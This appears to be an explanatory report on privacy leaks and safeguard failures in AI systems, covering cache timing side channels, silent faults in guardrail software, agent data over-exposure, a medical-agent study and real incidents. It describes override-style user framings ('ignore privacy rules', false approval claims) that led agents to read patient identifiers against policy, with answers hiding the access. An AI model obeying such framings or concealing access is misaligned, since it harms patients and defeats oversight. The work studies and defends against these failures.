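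The main commercial services now divide their caches. According to OpenAI's *API Prompt Caching*, the company does not share caches between organisations. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes separate caches for each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, though Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud separate them only by organisation. OpenAI turns caching on by default for supported models, so developers may rely on these boundaries without having chosen to use a cache.

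### Why hiding a fast response doesn't work

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the leak to servers that look up stored results by text alone. The fix is to include the customer's identity in the lookup, so that identical text from two customers doesn't match. But according to *Mirage* (2026), separating users' caches loses the benefit of sharing common prompt openings. Gu and colleagues expect the loss to be small because different users rarely send long identical openings, though that is less likely to hold when many people use one application with the same long instructions.

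Some researchers have instead proposed keeping a shared cache and delaying fast responses so that they look slow. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) show that this fails because the server still skips some work when a request matches the cache, so every request waiting behind it finishes earlier. On an otherwise idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An observer with requests in the queue can detect the match even if the matching response looks normal.

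Sun and Xiao measure leakage as an observer's advantage, which is the chance that the observer answers "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of that answer when it isn't. In a replay of real traffic at up to half of one server's capacity, a single test gave the observer an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays helped only when they were long. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the test and the length of the match.

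They also prove that customers can't benefit much from one another's text without leaking it. If k other customers have sent a text and the provider allows an advantage of at most ε, the average benefit to a customer within normal rate limits is at most

R × k × ε,

where R is the range of the benefit. If requests time out after 10 seconds, one other customer has sent the text and ε is 0.01, caching that customer's text can save at most 0.1 seconds on average. If ε is zero, the customer gains nothing, although the provider can still save computing work. *Isonomy* (2026) pursues that saving with a design for groups of servers that aims to isolate every request at nearly the throughput of full sharing.

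Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another. A single account can include several such groups, since resellers and software companies often serve many clients through one account. If several benefits offices used the same software company's account, the AI provider might treat them as one customer. To get separate caches for them, the software company would have to tell the provider which requests belong to which office.

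### Finding these flows by measurement

Label tracking inside an application, as in FIDES or CaMeL, does not detect either kind of leak. When the benefits assistant shows a caseworker a reply about a client in hiding, the label check passes because she is allowed to read it. The reply then travels across the network in packets, whose sizes and timing have no labels because they are not values in the program. With a shared cache, the leak happens on the provider's servers, between customers whose programs never exchange data.

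In the definition of noninterference, these signals belong in O, the outside observer's view. A tester can measure them without knowing how the system works internally, by recording many runs that differ only in the secret and checking whether the recordings differ. In Whisper Leak, the secret was the topic, and the researchers used a classifier to detect the difference. In the cache audit, the secret was whether someone had already sent the text, and the researchers compared response times with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

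A clear difference proves that information leaks, but a test that finds none may have missed a leak. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference at DeepSeek, even though the company's usage figures showed that the cache was working. The result also depends on what the tester records. A tester who timed only the matching request would have approved the delayed responses that Sun and Xiao defeated by timing the requests behind it.

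## Finding gaps by testing, and eighteen faults in guardrail software

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to language-model applications, includes a detector that searches text for forbidden patterns. In one version, the detector found a match in a model's output and reported it, but the toolkit released the output anyway. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) reproduced this fault and 17 similar ones in software for building and guarding AI applications. In each case a safety check was in place, but either the relevant data never reached it or its result never reached the decision.

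The NeMo detector returned a record with a field showing whether a pattern had matched. NeMo used a function called an output mapping to turn such results into decisions, but this detector didn't have one. NVIDIA's documentation page *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* says that in such cases the toolkit blocked "false" and numbers below 0.5 and allowed everything else. A record is neither a true-or-false value nor a number, so the toolkit allowed the output even when the record showed a match.

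The repair gave the detector its own mapping, which blocks text when a pattern matches (documented in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*). Liao ran the same text through both versions, and only the repaired one blocked it. The detector had already found the problem before the repair, so a better detector would not have helped.

That repair covered one detector and left the default rule in place for others. In 2026 NVIDIA removed the rule in version 0.24.0, according to its *Release Notes*. Built-in checks must now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text. The change also prevents errors with detectors that return "true" when they find a problem, since the default rule treated "true" as permission. The same release fixed other silent passes. For example, when NeMo couldn't read some safety verdicts, it had counted them as successful checks.

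NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* says that transformations do not apply to answers that the toolkit streams piece by piece. If the benefits office used a NeMo check to remove addresses from answers, it would have to turn off streaming or block any answer that contained an address.

### Four families of fault

Liao groups the 18 faults by the first broken link between the data and the decision.

Five of the faults are carrier faults, in which a check reads one object but the information it needs is attached to another. In one, Invariant, a program that checks an agent's steps against a policy, found a forbidden tool call nested inside a message. Invariant was meant to report only violations in pending steps, but the "pending" tag was attached only to the outer message, so it discarded the violation. The repair extended the tag to the nested call.

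The NeMo fault is one of five adapter faults, in which a check finds a problem but nothing converts its result into an action.

Four are authority faults, which occur when software describes the same event in two places and the check relies on the wrong one. Liao describes a forbidden tool call that appears in structured data while a text field beside it looks harmless, so a check that reads the text approves the call. The repaired software uses the description that the policy was written for.

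The remaining four are surface faults, in which the software gains a new kind of input or output that the check doesn't read. LiteLLM, a program that passes applications' requests to many AI models, repaired one in 2026. Its text checks covered ordinary chat requests but missed text in the Responses API, a newer request format that arranges messages differently. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4*, a release note, lists Azure Content Safety and a detector for passwords and other secrets among the affected checks. LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* reports that they had been "scanning an empty payload", which contains nothing for a check to block.

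### The canary contract

To confirm each fault, Liao used a test called a canary contract, which sends a harmless marker along one path and records what the check does. AgentLeak also planted canaries, but to find leaks rather than to test whether a particular control works.

Suppose the benefits office's email tool began supporting attachments in May, but the check for client addresses still read only the message text. In June the developers extended the check to attachments. A canary contract for this repair has five parts.

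1. **Version pair.** The tester runs the same test on the May and June versions.
2. **Intended boundary.** The tester records evidence that the check should already have covered attachments. Here the evidence is the office's rule on client addresses, which the check already enforced for message text. Without such evidence, the June change might be a new feature and not a repair.
3. **Marker.** The tester adds an invented client at 3 Marker Court to the database that the check uses. The tester then calls the email tool directly, so that the result doesn't depend on a language model's choices, and sends a letter to an outside test mailbox. The address appears only in the attachment.
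4. **Visibility.** The tester records the text that the check received and looks for 3 Marker Court in it.
5. **Decision.** The tester looks at whether the check blocked the email.

The last two parts correspond to the two conditions for coverage. The May version should fail both observations and the June version should pass both. Recording them separately helps to locate a fault:

| Check received the address | Email blocked | Likely explanation |
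|---|---|---|
| No | No | The attachment's text never reaches the check |
| Yes | No | The check misses the address, or its verdict has no effect |
| No | Yes | Something else blocked the email, so the check may still miss attachments |
| Yes | Yes | The check works for this attachment |

The marker's position matters more than its wording. If the tester also put the address in the message text, the May version would block the email and appear to cover attachments. Liao notes that a generic attack prompt with the same text in every field can hide a fault in the same way.

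Liao compared the full test with simpler ones on five of the faults. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five, because the applications still worked. Testing only whether the check detected the marker missed the NeMo fault and one in Haystack, another toolkit, because both failures came after detection.

Passing the test would show only that the office's check can stop the address 3 Marker Court in that kind of attachment, not that it would recognise "14 Mill Ln" as 14 Mill Lane. The office would also need to test an ordinary letter that should go through, because a check that blocked every attachment would pass the first test too.

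Developers can keep the test as a regression test, which they rerun after each change to catch anything that has stopped working. The office could keep one for each path on its list and rerun them whenever a tool, file format or software library changes. Its coverage claim would then be based on results from the current version.

Liao's study gives little evidence about how many new faults such a routine would find, because in each case a public repair had already shown where to put the marker. A tester looking for an unknown fault would have to guess which changes might have affected a check.

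### What the counts can and cannot show

Liao drew candidates from public repairs, issue reports and code histories. One search, for terms connected with monitoring and failure, produced 195 references and nine new candidates. Each fault in the final set had to meet six conditions:

- The faulty and repaired versions are identifiable.
- There is evidence that the developers intended the protection.
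- A marker with a predictable result appears only on the changed path.
- The faulty version runs its monitoring code.
- The faulty version misses the marker or fails to act on it.
- The repaired version corrects the same failure.

Liao excluded software that crashed visibly or blocked everything when it failed, because those faults are not silent.

The 18 faults come from 11 projects, including four from LiteLLM and three from the testing tool Promptfoo. In nine cases, a check missed a path that developers had meant it to cover. In eight, an existing policy had not been extended to a new kind of input or output that it should have covered. Liao leaves one unclassified.

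Liao also classified the faults by the most serious effect that the tests demonstrated:

- **Enforcement, 14 cases.** The fault affected a decision such as blocking text, pausing for human approval or limiting tool calls. In seven of these, the test showed the software taking a different action after the repair. In six it showed a difference at a configured enforcement point, and in one it used an artificial component to stand in for whatever would act on the result.
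- **Evidence for a judgement, 3 cases.** A program that evaluates safety, or a prompt about safety, received incomplete information.
- **Monitoring, 1 case.** Information was missing from a channel used to observe the system.

These counts don't measure how common the faults are. To estimate that, a researcher would have to test a representative sample of safety checks. Liao started from public repairs and kept those that were practical to reproduce, which leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and faults in products whose code is private. The split of 14, 3 and 1 has the same limitation. Most of the selected faults affected enforcement, perhaps partly because a blocked message is easier to test than a less complete report.

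A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed case. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Whisper Leak's false alarms, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 ÷ 55, or about 5%. This rate is the share of code changes that repair such a fault, which is different from the share of checks that have one. Liao later examined 300 recently closed code changes under a rule fixed in advance. The search terms matched 27 of them, including one further confirmed case and three that were still unresolved.

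The study also doesn't show that software updates broke checks that had once worked. For each fault, Liao tested a failing version and a repaired one, but did not establish that an earlier version had worked. LiteLLM's release notes hint that its checks had worked before, since they describe the repair as letting the checks "once again see" the text.

### Searching for over-exposure with AgentRaft

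A canary contract needs a control to test and a path to test it on. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) bases its measurements on the general limit that a control can check only the actions that cross the point where it is placed. AgentRaft, first released in March 2026, instead looks for paths through an agent's tools and tests what data the agent sends along them, whether or not a control is present.

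Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call the problem data over-exposure. Let T be the data from the user's files that the agent sends to a third party, I the data the user asked it to send, and N any other data that the task can't be done without. The agent over-exposes data if

T ∖ (I ∪ N) is not empty.

Suppose Amina asks the benefits assistant to email a client's rent to the landlord. I contains the rent, and N contains the client's name, because the landlord needs to know which tenant the email concerns. If the assistant also includes the client's diagnosis, the diagnosis is over-exposed. This can happen without an attacker, because a file tool often returns a whole record and the model may copy too much of it into the next call.

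AgentRaft looks for such cases in four steps.

1. **Build a graph.** Each point in the graph is a tool function, such as reading a file or sending an email. AgentRaft links two functions if the output of one can serve as input to the other. It first compares data types, which quickly rules out many pairs, and then asks a language model whether the remaining links make sense.
2. **Generate requests.** AgentRaft finds the paths from functions that retrieve private data to functions that send data to third parties. For each path, a language model writes realistic user requests that should make the agent follow it. AgentRaft decides beforehand which fields each request will ask the agent to send.
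3. **Track the data.** AgentRaft runs the requests and records what passes through each function. A language model looks for private fields that the agent has reworded or combined.
4. **Judge the result.** Three language models vote on whether the task could have succeeded without each extra field. If most think it could, AgentRaft reports the field as over-exposed.

Lin and colleagues tested this on four agents they built for office work, software development, social media and data analysis. They chose the tools after studying 6,675 listings in a public marketplace.

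| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Reported paths that human reviewers confirmed | 295 of 319 (92.5%) |
| Real links between functions that the graph included | 653 of 720 (90.7%) |
| Generated requests that triggered the intended path | 2,207 of 2,370 (93.1%) |
| Known over-exposing paths in the office agent found with 150 requests | 75 of 76 (98.7%) |

The 98.7% is a share of 76 known paths, all of which AgentRaft itself had reported in the earlier test and reviewers had confirmed. A path that AgentRaft always misses could not be among them, so the figure does not measure how many of all over-exposing paths it finds. Lin and colleagues give no overall detection rate, since nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent could over-expose data. The comparison does show that the graph saves effort, because tests devised by a language model without it uncovered at most nine of the 76 with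 the same number of requests.

Lin and colleagues then tested five existing agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Over-exposure occurred on 759 (32.5%) of the 2,337 paths that the agents followed. A path counted if any of its five requests caused over-exposure. Across individual runs, the rate was 26.3%, ranging from 11.7% for Claude Code to 33.6% for Codex.

All five programs used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so these differences reflect the software around the model. They don't show how Claude Code or Codex behaves with its own company's models. Lin and colleagues checked only some of these results by hand. If reviewers confirmed the same share of reports as in the earlier test, about 700 of the 759 paths would be real, or 30% of the total.

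### How far to trust the vote

Whether the landlord needs a field is a judgement, so AgentRaft's results depend on the votes of its three judges, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Lin and colleagues compared the outcome of the vote with human labels for 961 fields from 400 requests. The two matched for 934 fields (97.2%).

On 263 fields from the office agent, voting cut the number of errors to seven, from between 30 and 38 for each model alone. Three judges with those error rates would produce about 11 wrong majority decisions if their mistakes were independent. The test therefore gives no sign that the models tended to make the same mistakes, which would have made voting much less useful.

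The human labels are also uncertain. Two researchers labelled the fields separately, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the mix of labels in this test, this implies they initially agreed on roughly 95% of fields. The vote matched the final labels slightly more often than that, so some of its apparent errors may be borderline cases on which people also differ.

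The test was also easier than real use would be. Each generated request specified which fields to send, whereas a caseworker might write "send the landlord what he needs". Two of the judges had also helped prepare the tests. Qwen3-Plus wrote the requests, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built the graph and invented the private data.

The judges receive the request, the description of the sending tool and the data sent, but not an organisation's own rules. They might mark a date of birth as unnecessary even if a housing association requires it to identify a tenant. A list of allowed fields like AgentLeak's could include such a rule, but somebody has to write a list for each task.

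### Paths missing from the graph

AgentRaft can't generate a test for a path that its graph doesn't contain. The graph missed 67 of the 720 real links, mostly because the tools' descriptions didn't make a dependency clear or used unusual data formats. Longer paths are more likely to be missing a link. If the misses were independent, the graph would contain a complete three-link path only about 75% of the time (0.907³).

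To avoid endless loops, AgentRaft also skips any path that uses the same function more than once. Suppose the benefits assistant opens a client's file, finds the name of the client's former partner, opens the partner's file and then emails the landlord. AgentRaft would not test this path because it uses the file-reading function twice, even though it could expose two people's data. If the office adds or changes a tool while the system is running, the graph may need checking again.

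Lin and colleagues define the problem in a way that excludes other paths. They treat the user and the components that work only for that user as one trusted group, so a message between two such components never counts as over-exposure. An AgentRaft report would therefore omit many of the internal messages that AgentLeak counted as violations.

The benefits assistant's log falls outside the graph for another reason. The graph contains only tool functions, and writing the log involves no tool call. A client's address in the log could still meet the definition of over-exposure, because a third party hosts the log.

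## Patient identifiers in healthcare and access that the answer does not show

In one test from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a set of privacy tests for AI agents, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 had to report two of a patient's laboratory values from a simulated hospital system. It could have requested just those two fields, but it requested the whole record, which brought the patient's national identity number and home address into its context. Its answer contained only the two values, so anyone checking only the answer would have found nothing wrong. When asked a follow-up question, the agent revealed the identity number.

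Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often medical agents read identifiers they don't need and how often the answer shows that they did. They based their test on a stricter version of the minimum-necessary standard, a US legal rule.

### What the minimum-necessary standard requires

The minimum necessary standard is part of the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy. According to *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the rule requires hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the minimum health information necessary for the purpose.

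The standard does not apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives information to treat a patient, when the information goes to the patient, when the patient has authorised the use or disclosure, or when another law requires it. HHS's *FAQ 208* explains that disclosures between providers for treatment are exempt, but uses of the information for treatment are not. The exemption is therefore narrower than Lee and colleagues suggest when they describe the standard as exempting treatment. For example, the standard applies when an agent reads its own hospital's records to help a doctor there, but not when it requests a patient's file from another hospital for treatment.

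A hospital can comply with the regulation for internal uses by setting rules for each role. As of July 2026, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* requires an organisation to identify which staff need access to which categories of information. The organisation must make reasonable efforts to limit their access to those categories. A policy may give staff who treat patients access to entire records if it explicitly justifies this. HHS does not require anyone to review each use.

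A rule that judges every tool call is stricter. Let F be the fields an agent reads, P the fields its role allows and T the fields its task needs. The two rules are:

- role-based access: F ⊆ P
- per-call necessity: F ⊆ T

Suppose a kidney specialist may open entire records and asks an agent to work out the stage of a patient's kidney disease. If the agent also fetches the patient's home address, it stays within the specialist's access rights but violates per-call necessity, because the task doesn't require the address. Lee and colleagues present per-call necessity as a rule a hospital could choose to impose on agents, not as a legal test. One reason to impose it is that every field an agent reads also goes to the company that hosts its model.

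HHS amended the Privacy Rule in November 2026. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists among its changes faster access for patients to their own records and new provisions on sharing data with social services. A hospital writing rules for an agent should work from the amended text.

### How the silent-access study worked

Lee and colleagues generated 100 synthetic patient records and replaced the direct identifiers, such as names and social security numbers, with canaries. The agent had three tools. One returned ten kinds of identifier and had an instruction in its description to call it only for tasks that explicitly required identifiers. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results with the identifiers removed.

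Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers. They included staging kidney disease and checking for drug interactions. The other four, such as confirming a date of birth, could not succeed without identifiers. The researchers ran the tasks at four policy levels:

- **Adversarial.** The instructions told the agent to gather everything it could with every tool.
- **No policy.** The instructions did not mention privacy, although the tool's own description still did.
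- **Brief instruction.** The agent was to access identifiers only when strictly necessary.
- **Full policy.** A hospital policy modelled on the minimum-necessary standard classed the identifier tool as restricted.

They also varied how the user framed the request. One framing was a plain request. In the others, the user posed as a senior auditor, demanded a particular data format, invoked an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy rules, told it to fetch the full record first, or claimed without evidence that every tool call already had approval. The tasks that needed identifiers used only five of the seven framings, because the instruction to ignore privacy rules and the claim of approval make sense as attacks only when the agent has no good reason to read identifiers. The number of trials was:

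- tasks that needed no identifiers: 5 tasks × 7 framings × 4 levels × 100 patients = 14,000
- tasks that needed identifiers: 4 tasks × 5 framings × 4 levels × 100 patients = 8,000
- total for one model and one set of wordings: 22,000

Three models went through this with five sets of wordings each, and two models with one set each. That makes 17 rounds of 22,000 trials, or 374,000 in total.

In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call and then wrote an answer from the results, with no further calls allowed. Unnecessary access means that the model called the identifier tool for a task that didn't need it. The access is silent if no canary then appears in the final answer. If N trials include s with silent access and v in which a canary does appear, then

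- rate of unnecessary access = (s + v) ÷ N
- rate of silent access = s ÷ N
- share of unnecessary calls that the answer doesn't show = s ÷ (s + v).

AgentLeak also compared internal paths with the final answer, but it looked for private text on those paths, whereas Lee and colleagues ask whether the task justified making the call.

### Rates by model and policy

The first two columns of figures combine the three non-adversarial levels. The 86% is calculated from the study's rounded rates.

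| Model | Unnecessary access | Silent access | Silent access under the full policy | Unnecessary calls under the full policy that the answer didn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% | About 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | No calls |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No calls |

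Stricter policies reduced unnecessary access. For the first three models, the rate ranged from 13.8% to 96.9% at the adversarial level and from 1.3% to 6.7% under the full policy. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 20.9% at the adversarial level to 0.5% with no policy, and to zero with either the brief instruction or the full policy. Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls at any level.

The answers often did not show what the models had read. Under the full policy, between 48% and 93% of the three models' unnecessary calls left no canary in the answer. A good answer about kidney function does not need to mention the patient's passport number, even if the model has read it, so checking the answer more carefully would not reveal the access. These percentages may be slightly too high, since a search for the canaries' text could miss an identifier that the model had reworded.

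The average rates depend heavily on the mix of framings, which the study weighted equally. Outside the adversarial level, the three models called the identifier tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with a plain request, compared with 43% to 76% when the user claimed to have approval. Under the full policy, silent access occurred only when users claimed approval, told the agent to ignore the rules or asked for the full record first. With a claim of approval, Qwen3.6-Plus silently accessed identifiers in 191 of 500 trials. In one of these trials, its reasoning cited the policy's restriction on the tool but treated the user's instruction as overriding it.

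A hospital whose staff mostly make plain requests should therefore see far fewer unnecessary calls than the table suggests. The hospital sets the policy, even when a user tells the agent to fetch the full record. In these trials, an unsupported sentence from the user was often enough to make the agent ignore that policy. The study didn't test instructions planted in the records.

Reading identifiers brought no clear benefit. For each of the three models, answers scored about the same for completeness whether or not the model had called the tool. This evidence is fairly weak because the two AI models that scored the answers often disagreed.

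With the brief instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls, but it also failed to make 15.4% of the calls that tasks required, or about 308 of 2,000. A model that never accessed identifiers would make no unnecessary calls but could not confirm a date of birth, so a hospital has to measure both errors. Cost limited the tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to one run with one set of wordings, and reasoning settings differed between models. The ranking of the models is therefore less certain than the finding that answers hide access.

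### Gates that check a call before it runs

A pre-execution gate decides whether to allow a tool call before the tool returns any data. Lee and colleagues tested three gates on the same 5,188 calls to the identifier tool, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the full policy. The tasks required 3,832 of these calls but not the other 1,356. None of the gates saw the identifiers. The two gates that used a model saw the user's request, the policy, the proposed call and DeepSeek's reasoning up to that point.

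| Gate | Unnecessary calls allowed | Required calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro judging its own calls | 0.885% (12) | 1.253% (48) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 judging DeepSeek's calls | 0% | 0.574% (22) |
| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of the trials that needed no identifiers. DeepSeek's gate reduced this to about 0.02%, and the other two gates reduced it to zero. All 12 calls that DeepSeek wrongly allowed came from requests to ignore the privacy rules, so the framing that had misled the model as an agent sometimes also misled it as a judge.

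These results are an upper bound on how well such gates would work. The researchers labeled each task by whether the clinical and laboratory fields were enough to complete it, then gave the two model gates the same test as their decision rule. The experiment therefore measured how well a model applies a criterion it is given. The fixed rule made no errors because it read the labels.

A hospital would have to write its own criterion, and many requests would not fit neatly into one type. If a doctor asks an agent to check a patient's kidney function and draft a letter about it, the check needs no identifiers, but the letter needs a name and address. Clinicians did not review the study's labels, so a hospital might classify even the simpler tasks differently.

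Blocking errors may also be more common in practice. For required calls, Lee and colleagues tested the gates only on plain requests and claimed emergencies. The calls were a fixed set, so DeepSeek could not retry or look for another route after a refusal. They recommend letting staff override a refusal with a logged justification, since people may otherwise find ways around the gate.

They consider a fixed rule sufficient when a hospital knows the type of task in advance. The hospital could even withhold the identifier tool from agents that do only clinical reasoning. A model is useful as a gate when it has to infer the purpose from free text, but it adds another call, and if another company runs the model, that company also receives the request.

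A gate on one tool also covers only that tool. Doctors' notes often contain names, so the study's clean separation between identifiers and clinical data would not hold for them. The study's gate checked each call as a whole, and each call returned ten kinds of identifier. In the *PrivacyPeek* example, the agent needed some of the record, so a gate would have to check which fields the agent requested to prevent the unnecessary access.

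Hospitals already log who opens which record. Lee and colleagues propose that these logs also record each agent call with its task and purpose. Without the task, an auditor could see that an agent read an address but not whether it needed to.

### A fleet of nine agents in production

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the security of nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model execute commands, edit files and send messages. Maiti identifies six threats and designs four layers of protection: a sandbox, a proxy for credentials, limits on network destinations, and rules about which text to trust.

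| Threat | Control in the full design | Control in the latest machine setup, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords and access keys | A separate proxy holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests | Keys in files that only their owner should be able to read |
| Harmful commands | A sandbox between the agent and the operating system | Separate user accounts |
| Data sent to outside servers | A list of allowed destinations for each agent | Filtering of domain lookups and a log of outgoing connections |
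| Planted instructions and false identities | Verified sender details, labels on untrusted text and rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt |
| Patient data in databases | No dedicated layer | None listed |
| Differences between machines | Automated audits | First audit on 11 March |

The abstract describes the four layers as developed and deployed, but the paper later calls the full design the "current migration target". The production evidence is therefore about the earlier machines. Maiti also refers to 90 days of hardening, but the paper dates from March 2026, less than two months after the first machine was set up on 3 February.

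The audit found four serious problems on three of the nine machines:

- 12 access keys in a startup file on one machine
- a configuration file on the same machine, containing all the agent's stored credentials, that every user of the machine could read
- a configuration file with the same fault on a second machine
- a key to the company's AI model service in a startup file on a third machine

The company fixed all four on the day of the audit. Some less serious findings, such as access tokens in files across the agents' workspaces, were still open when Maiti wrote. The other six machines had no findings above low severity. The problems involved credentials, not patient records, though a stolen key could let an attacker reach those records.

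These faults remained even though the company had tightened permissions on credential files in its February setup and released another setup on 9 March, two days before the audit. Maiti calls the underlying problem configuration drift, in which machines that should be identical gradually diverge. Security controls were inconsistent across the fleet, and one agent ran version 20.0.0 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript, while another ran 22.22.1, the version in the March setup. A fix protects only the machines that receive it, so the company has to state which machines it checked when it makes a claim about coverage. Rerunning a canary contract on each machine would show which ones still lacked a fix.

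The auditor was an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target in the fleet. It could not change the log of its own actions, but Maiti accepts that this doesn't remove the risk and suggests conventional scanners as one alternative.

Maiti compares the full design with eleven cases from an earlier study in which Shapira and colleagues tested OpenClaw agents. Maiti claims coverage of all eleven in the abstract and direct protection in nine in a later section. The paper's table supports direct protection in eight, plus one partial case. Of the remaining two, one concerns the model's provider and the other is helpful behaviour that needs no defence. The comparison rests on reasoning about the design, and Maiti gives no success rates for attacks against the finished system.

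The network layer would block a connection to an unknown server, but, as with Copilot's allowlist, data could still leave through permitted services. Some agents are allowed to connect to GitHub, Slack and Telegram, where they could post patient data for others to read.

None of the four layers limits which patient fields an agent reads. Maiti says that a lack of column restrictions and query audits creates a risk, but the four layers include neither. A sandboxed agent that holds no keys of its own and can reach only approved destinations could still fetch an entire record to report two laboratory values.

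### An uninvited notetaker in an Ontario hospital

On 23 September 2024, doctors at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, held a video meeting about patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, an AI tool that transcribes meetings, joined and recorded it without notice. The Otter.ai account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario explains how this happened in a letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

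The doctor had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser did not remove him when he left, so the invitation stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device, and it used the meeting link in his calendar to join. Afterwards it emailed the invitees a summary and access to the transcript, which included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

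Scassa emphasises in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the software acted as the doctor's agent. He no longer attended these meetings, but the software could join one and share the notes without his direct involvement. No attacker was involved, and the tool worked as designed.

| Path | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation (entry) | A former doctor kept a working link | The hospital cancelled the invitation; the commissioner's office recommended an audit of how access ends when staff leave |
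| Video meeting (entry) | The tool joined as a participant | The commissioner's office recommended a virtual lobby in which the host approves each person |
| Email (exit) | The recipient list had 65 people | 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it; the commissioner's office told the hospital to follow up on the other 12 |
| Otter.ai's servers (exit) | The company may have kept the recording | The hospital asked the doctor to request deletion but got no confirmation; the commissioner's office told it to ask Otter.ai directly |

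The hospital discovered the recording only because Otter.ai emailed the notes to everyone. If it had sent them only to the account holder, the same patient data would still have left the hospital, and staff might never have known. The 12 people who did not reply had apparently left the hospital too, which suggests that the list had other outdated entries besides the former doctor's name.

The hospital also blocked AI transcription tools on its own network, updated its training and told staff to check participant lists for unapproved tools before discussing patients. The network block would not have prevented this incident, because the account holder was no longer at the hospital and the tool reached the meeting through his personal calendar. Removing him from the invitation would have kept the tool out. A lobby would have let the host refuse the tool even with the old invitation in place,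 if the host recognised it.

A meeting lobby lets the host screen only those who join as participants. If an invited doctor runs a transcription app on a phone beside the computer, the host sees no extra participant to refuse. To prevent this, the hospital relies on its rule that staff use only approved tools. The commissioner's office asked the hospital to state more clearly that staff must not use personal devices for hospital work.

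## Case files in social services and data entered outside the approved system

The Ontario hospital relied partly on a rule that staff use only approved tools. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a court report for a department that had no specific rule about such tools and did not block them. The worker was allowed to read the case file, but using ChatGPT sent details of the family to OpenAI. ChatGPT's text also understated the risk to the child.

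The main account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, which regulates how Victoria's public bodies handle personal information. The office began investigating after the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing reported the incident in December 2023.

### A court report drafted with ChatGPT

The worker drafted the report around September 2023. Such reports help the Children's Court decide whether a child needs protection and can stay at home. In this case, the parents faced charges for sexual offences, but not against the child.

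The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. The regulator concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other details about the child, both parents and a carer. Names appeared often in the passages that looked machine-written, and a worker trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all first and put them back afterwards. There were also indications from the worker's team that the worker had entered client names when showing colleagues how to use the tool.

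Nobody could directly check what staff had typed into ChatGPT, because the department's logs showed visits to the website but not what was entered there, and each conversation was recorded in the user's own account.

The worst error in the report concerned a doll that, according to one passage, the father had used for sexual purposes. A later passage listed it among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development. A manager reviewed and signed the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, a department lawyer noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department replaced the report, and the errors did not change any decision about the child.

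Information therefore flowed in both directions along an unguarded path. The family's details went to a company not authorized to receive them. The text that came back was untrusted in Biba's terms, but nothing in the finished report distinguished it from the worker's own assessment.

### How many others had done the same

The department tried to estimate wider use in two ways. First, senior staff reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. The signs included American spelling, unusually positive descriptions and sentences that made no sense. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a passage came from ChatGPT or was poor work, so the 100 cases are unconfirmed. The true number could also be higher, because careful editing would remove the signs.

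The department also checked its website logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited ChatGPT on department devices. That figure includes harmless uses and excludes visits from personal phones. The department emailed these employees to ask what they used AI for, and ten replied.

In its formal response, the department called the court report an isolated incident. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner examined nine documents from the 100 cases and thought staff had probably entered personal information for those too. None of the errors in them was as serious as the one about the doll.

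### The order to block AI tools

At the time of the incident, the department had a general policy on acceptable use of technology, online training in privacy and security, and a code of conduct. It had briefed managers on the risks of generative AI but had not trained other staff on these tools. It could block websites, but there was no evidence that it had blocked any AI tool.

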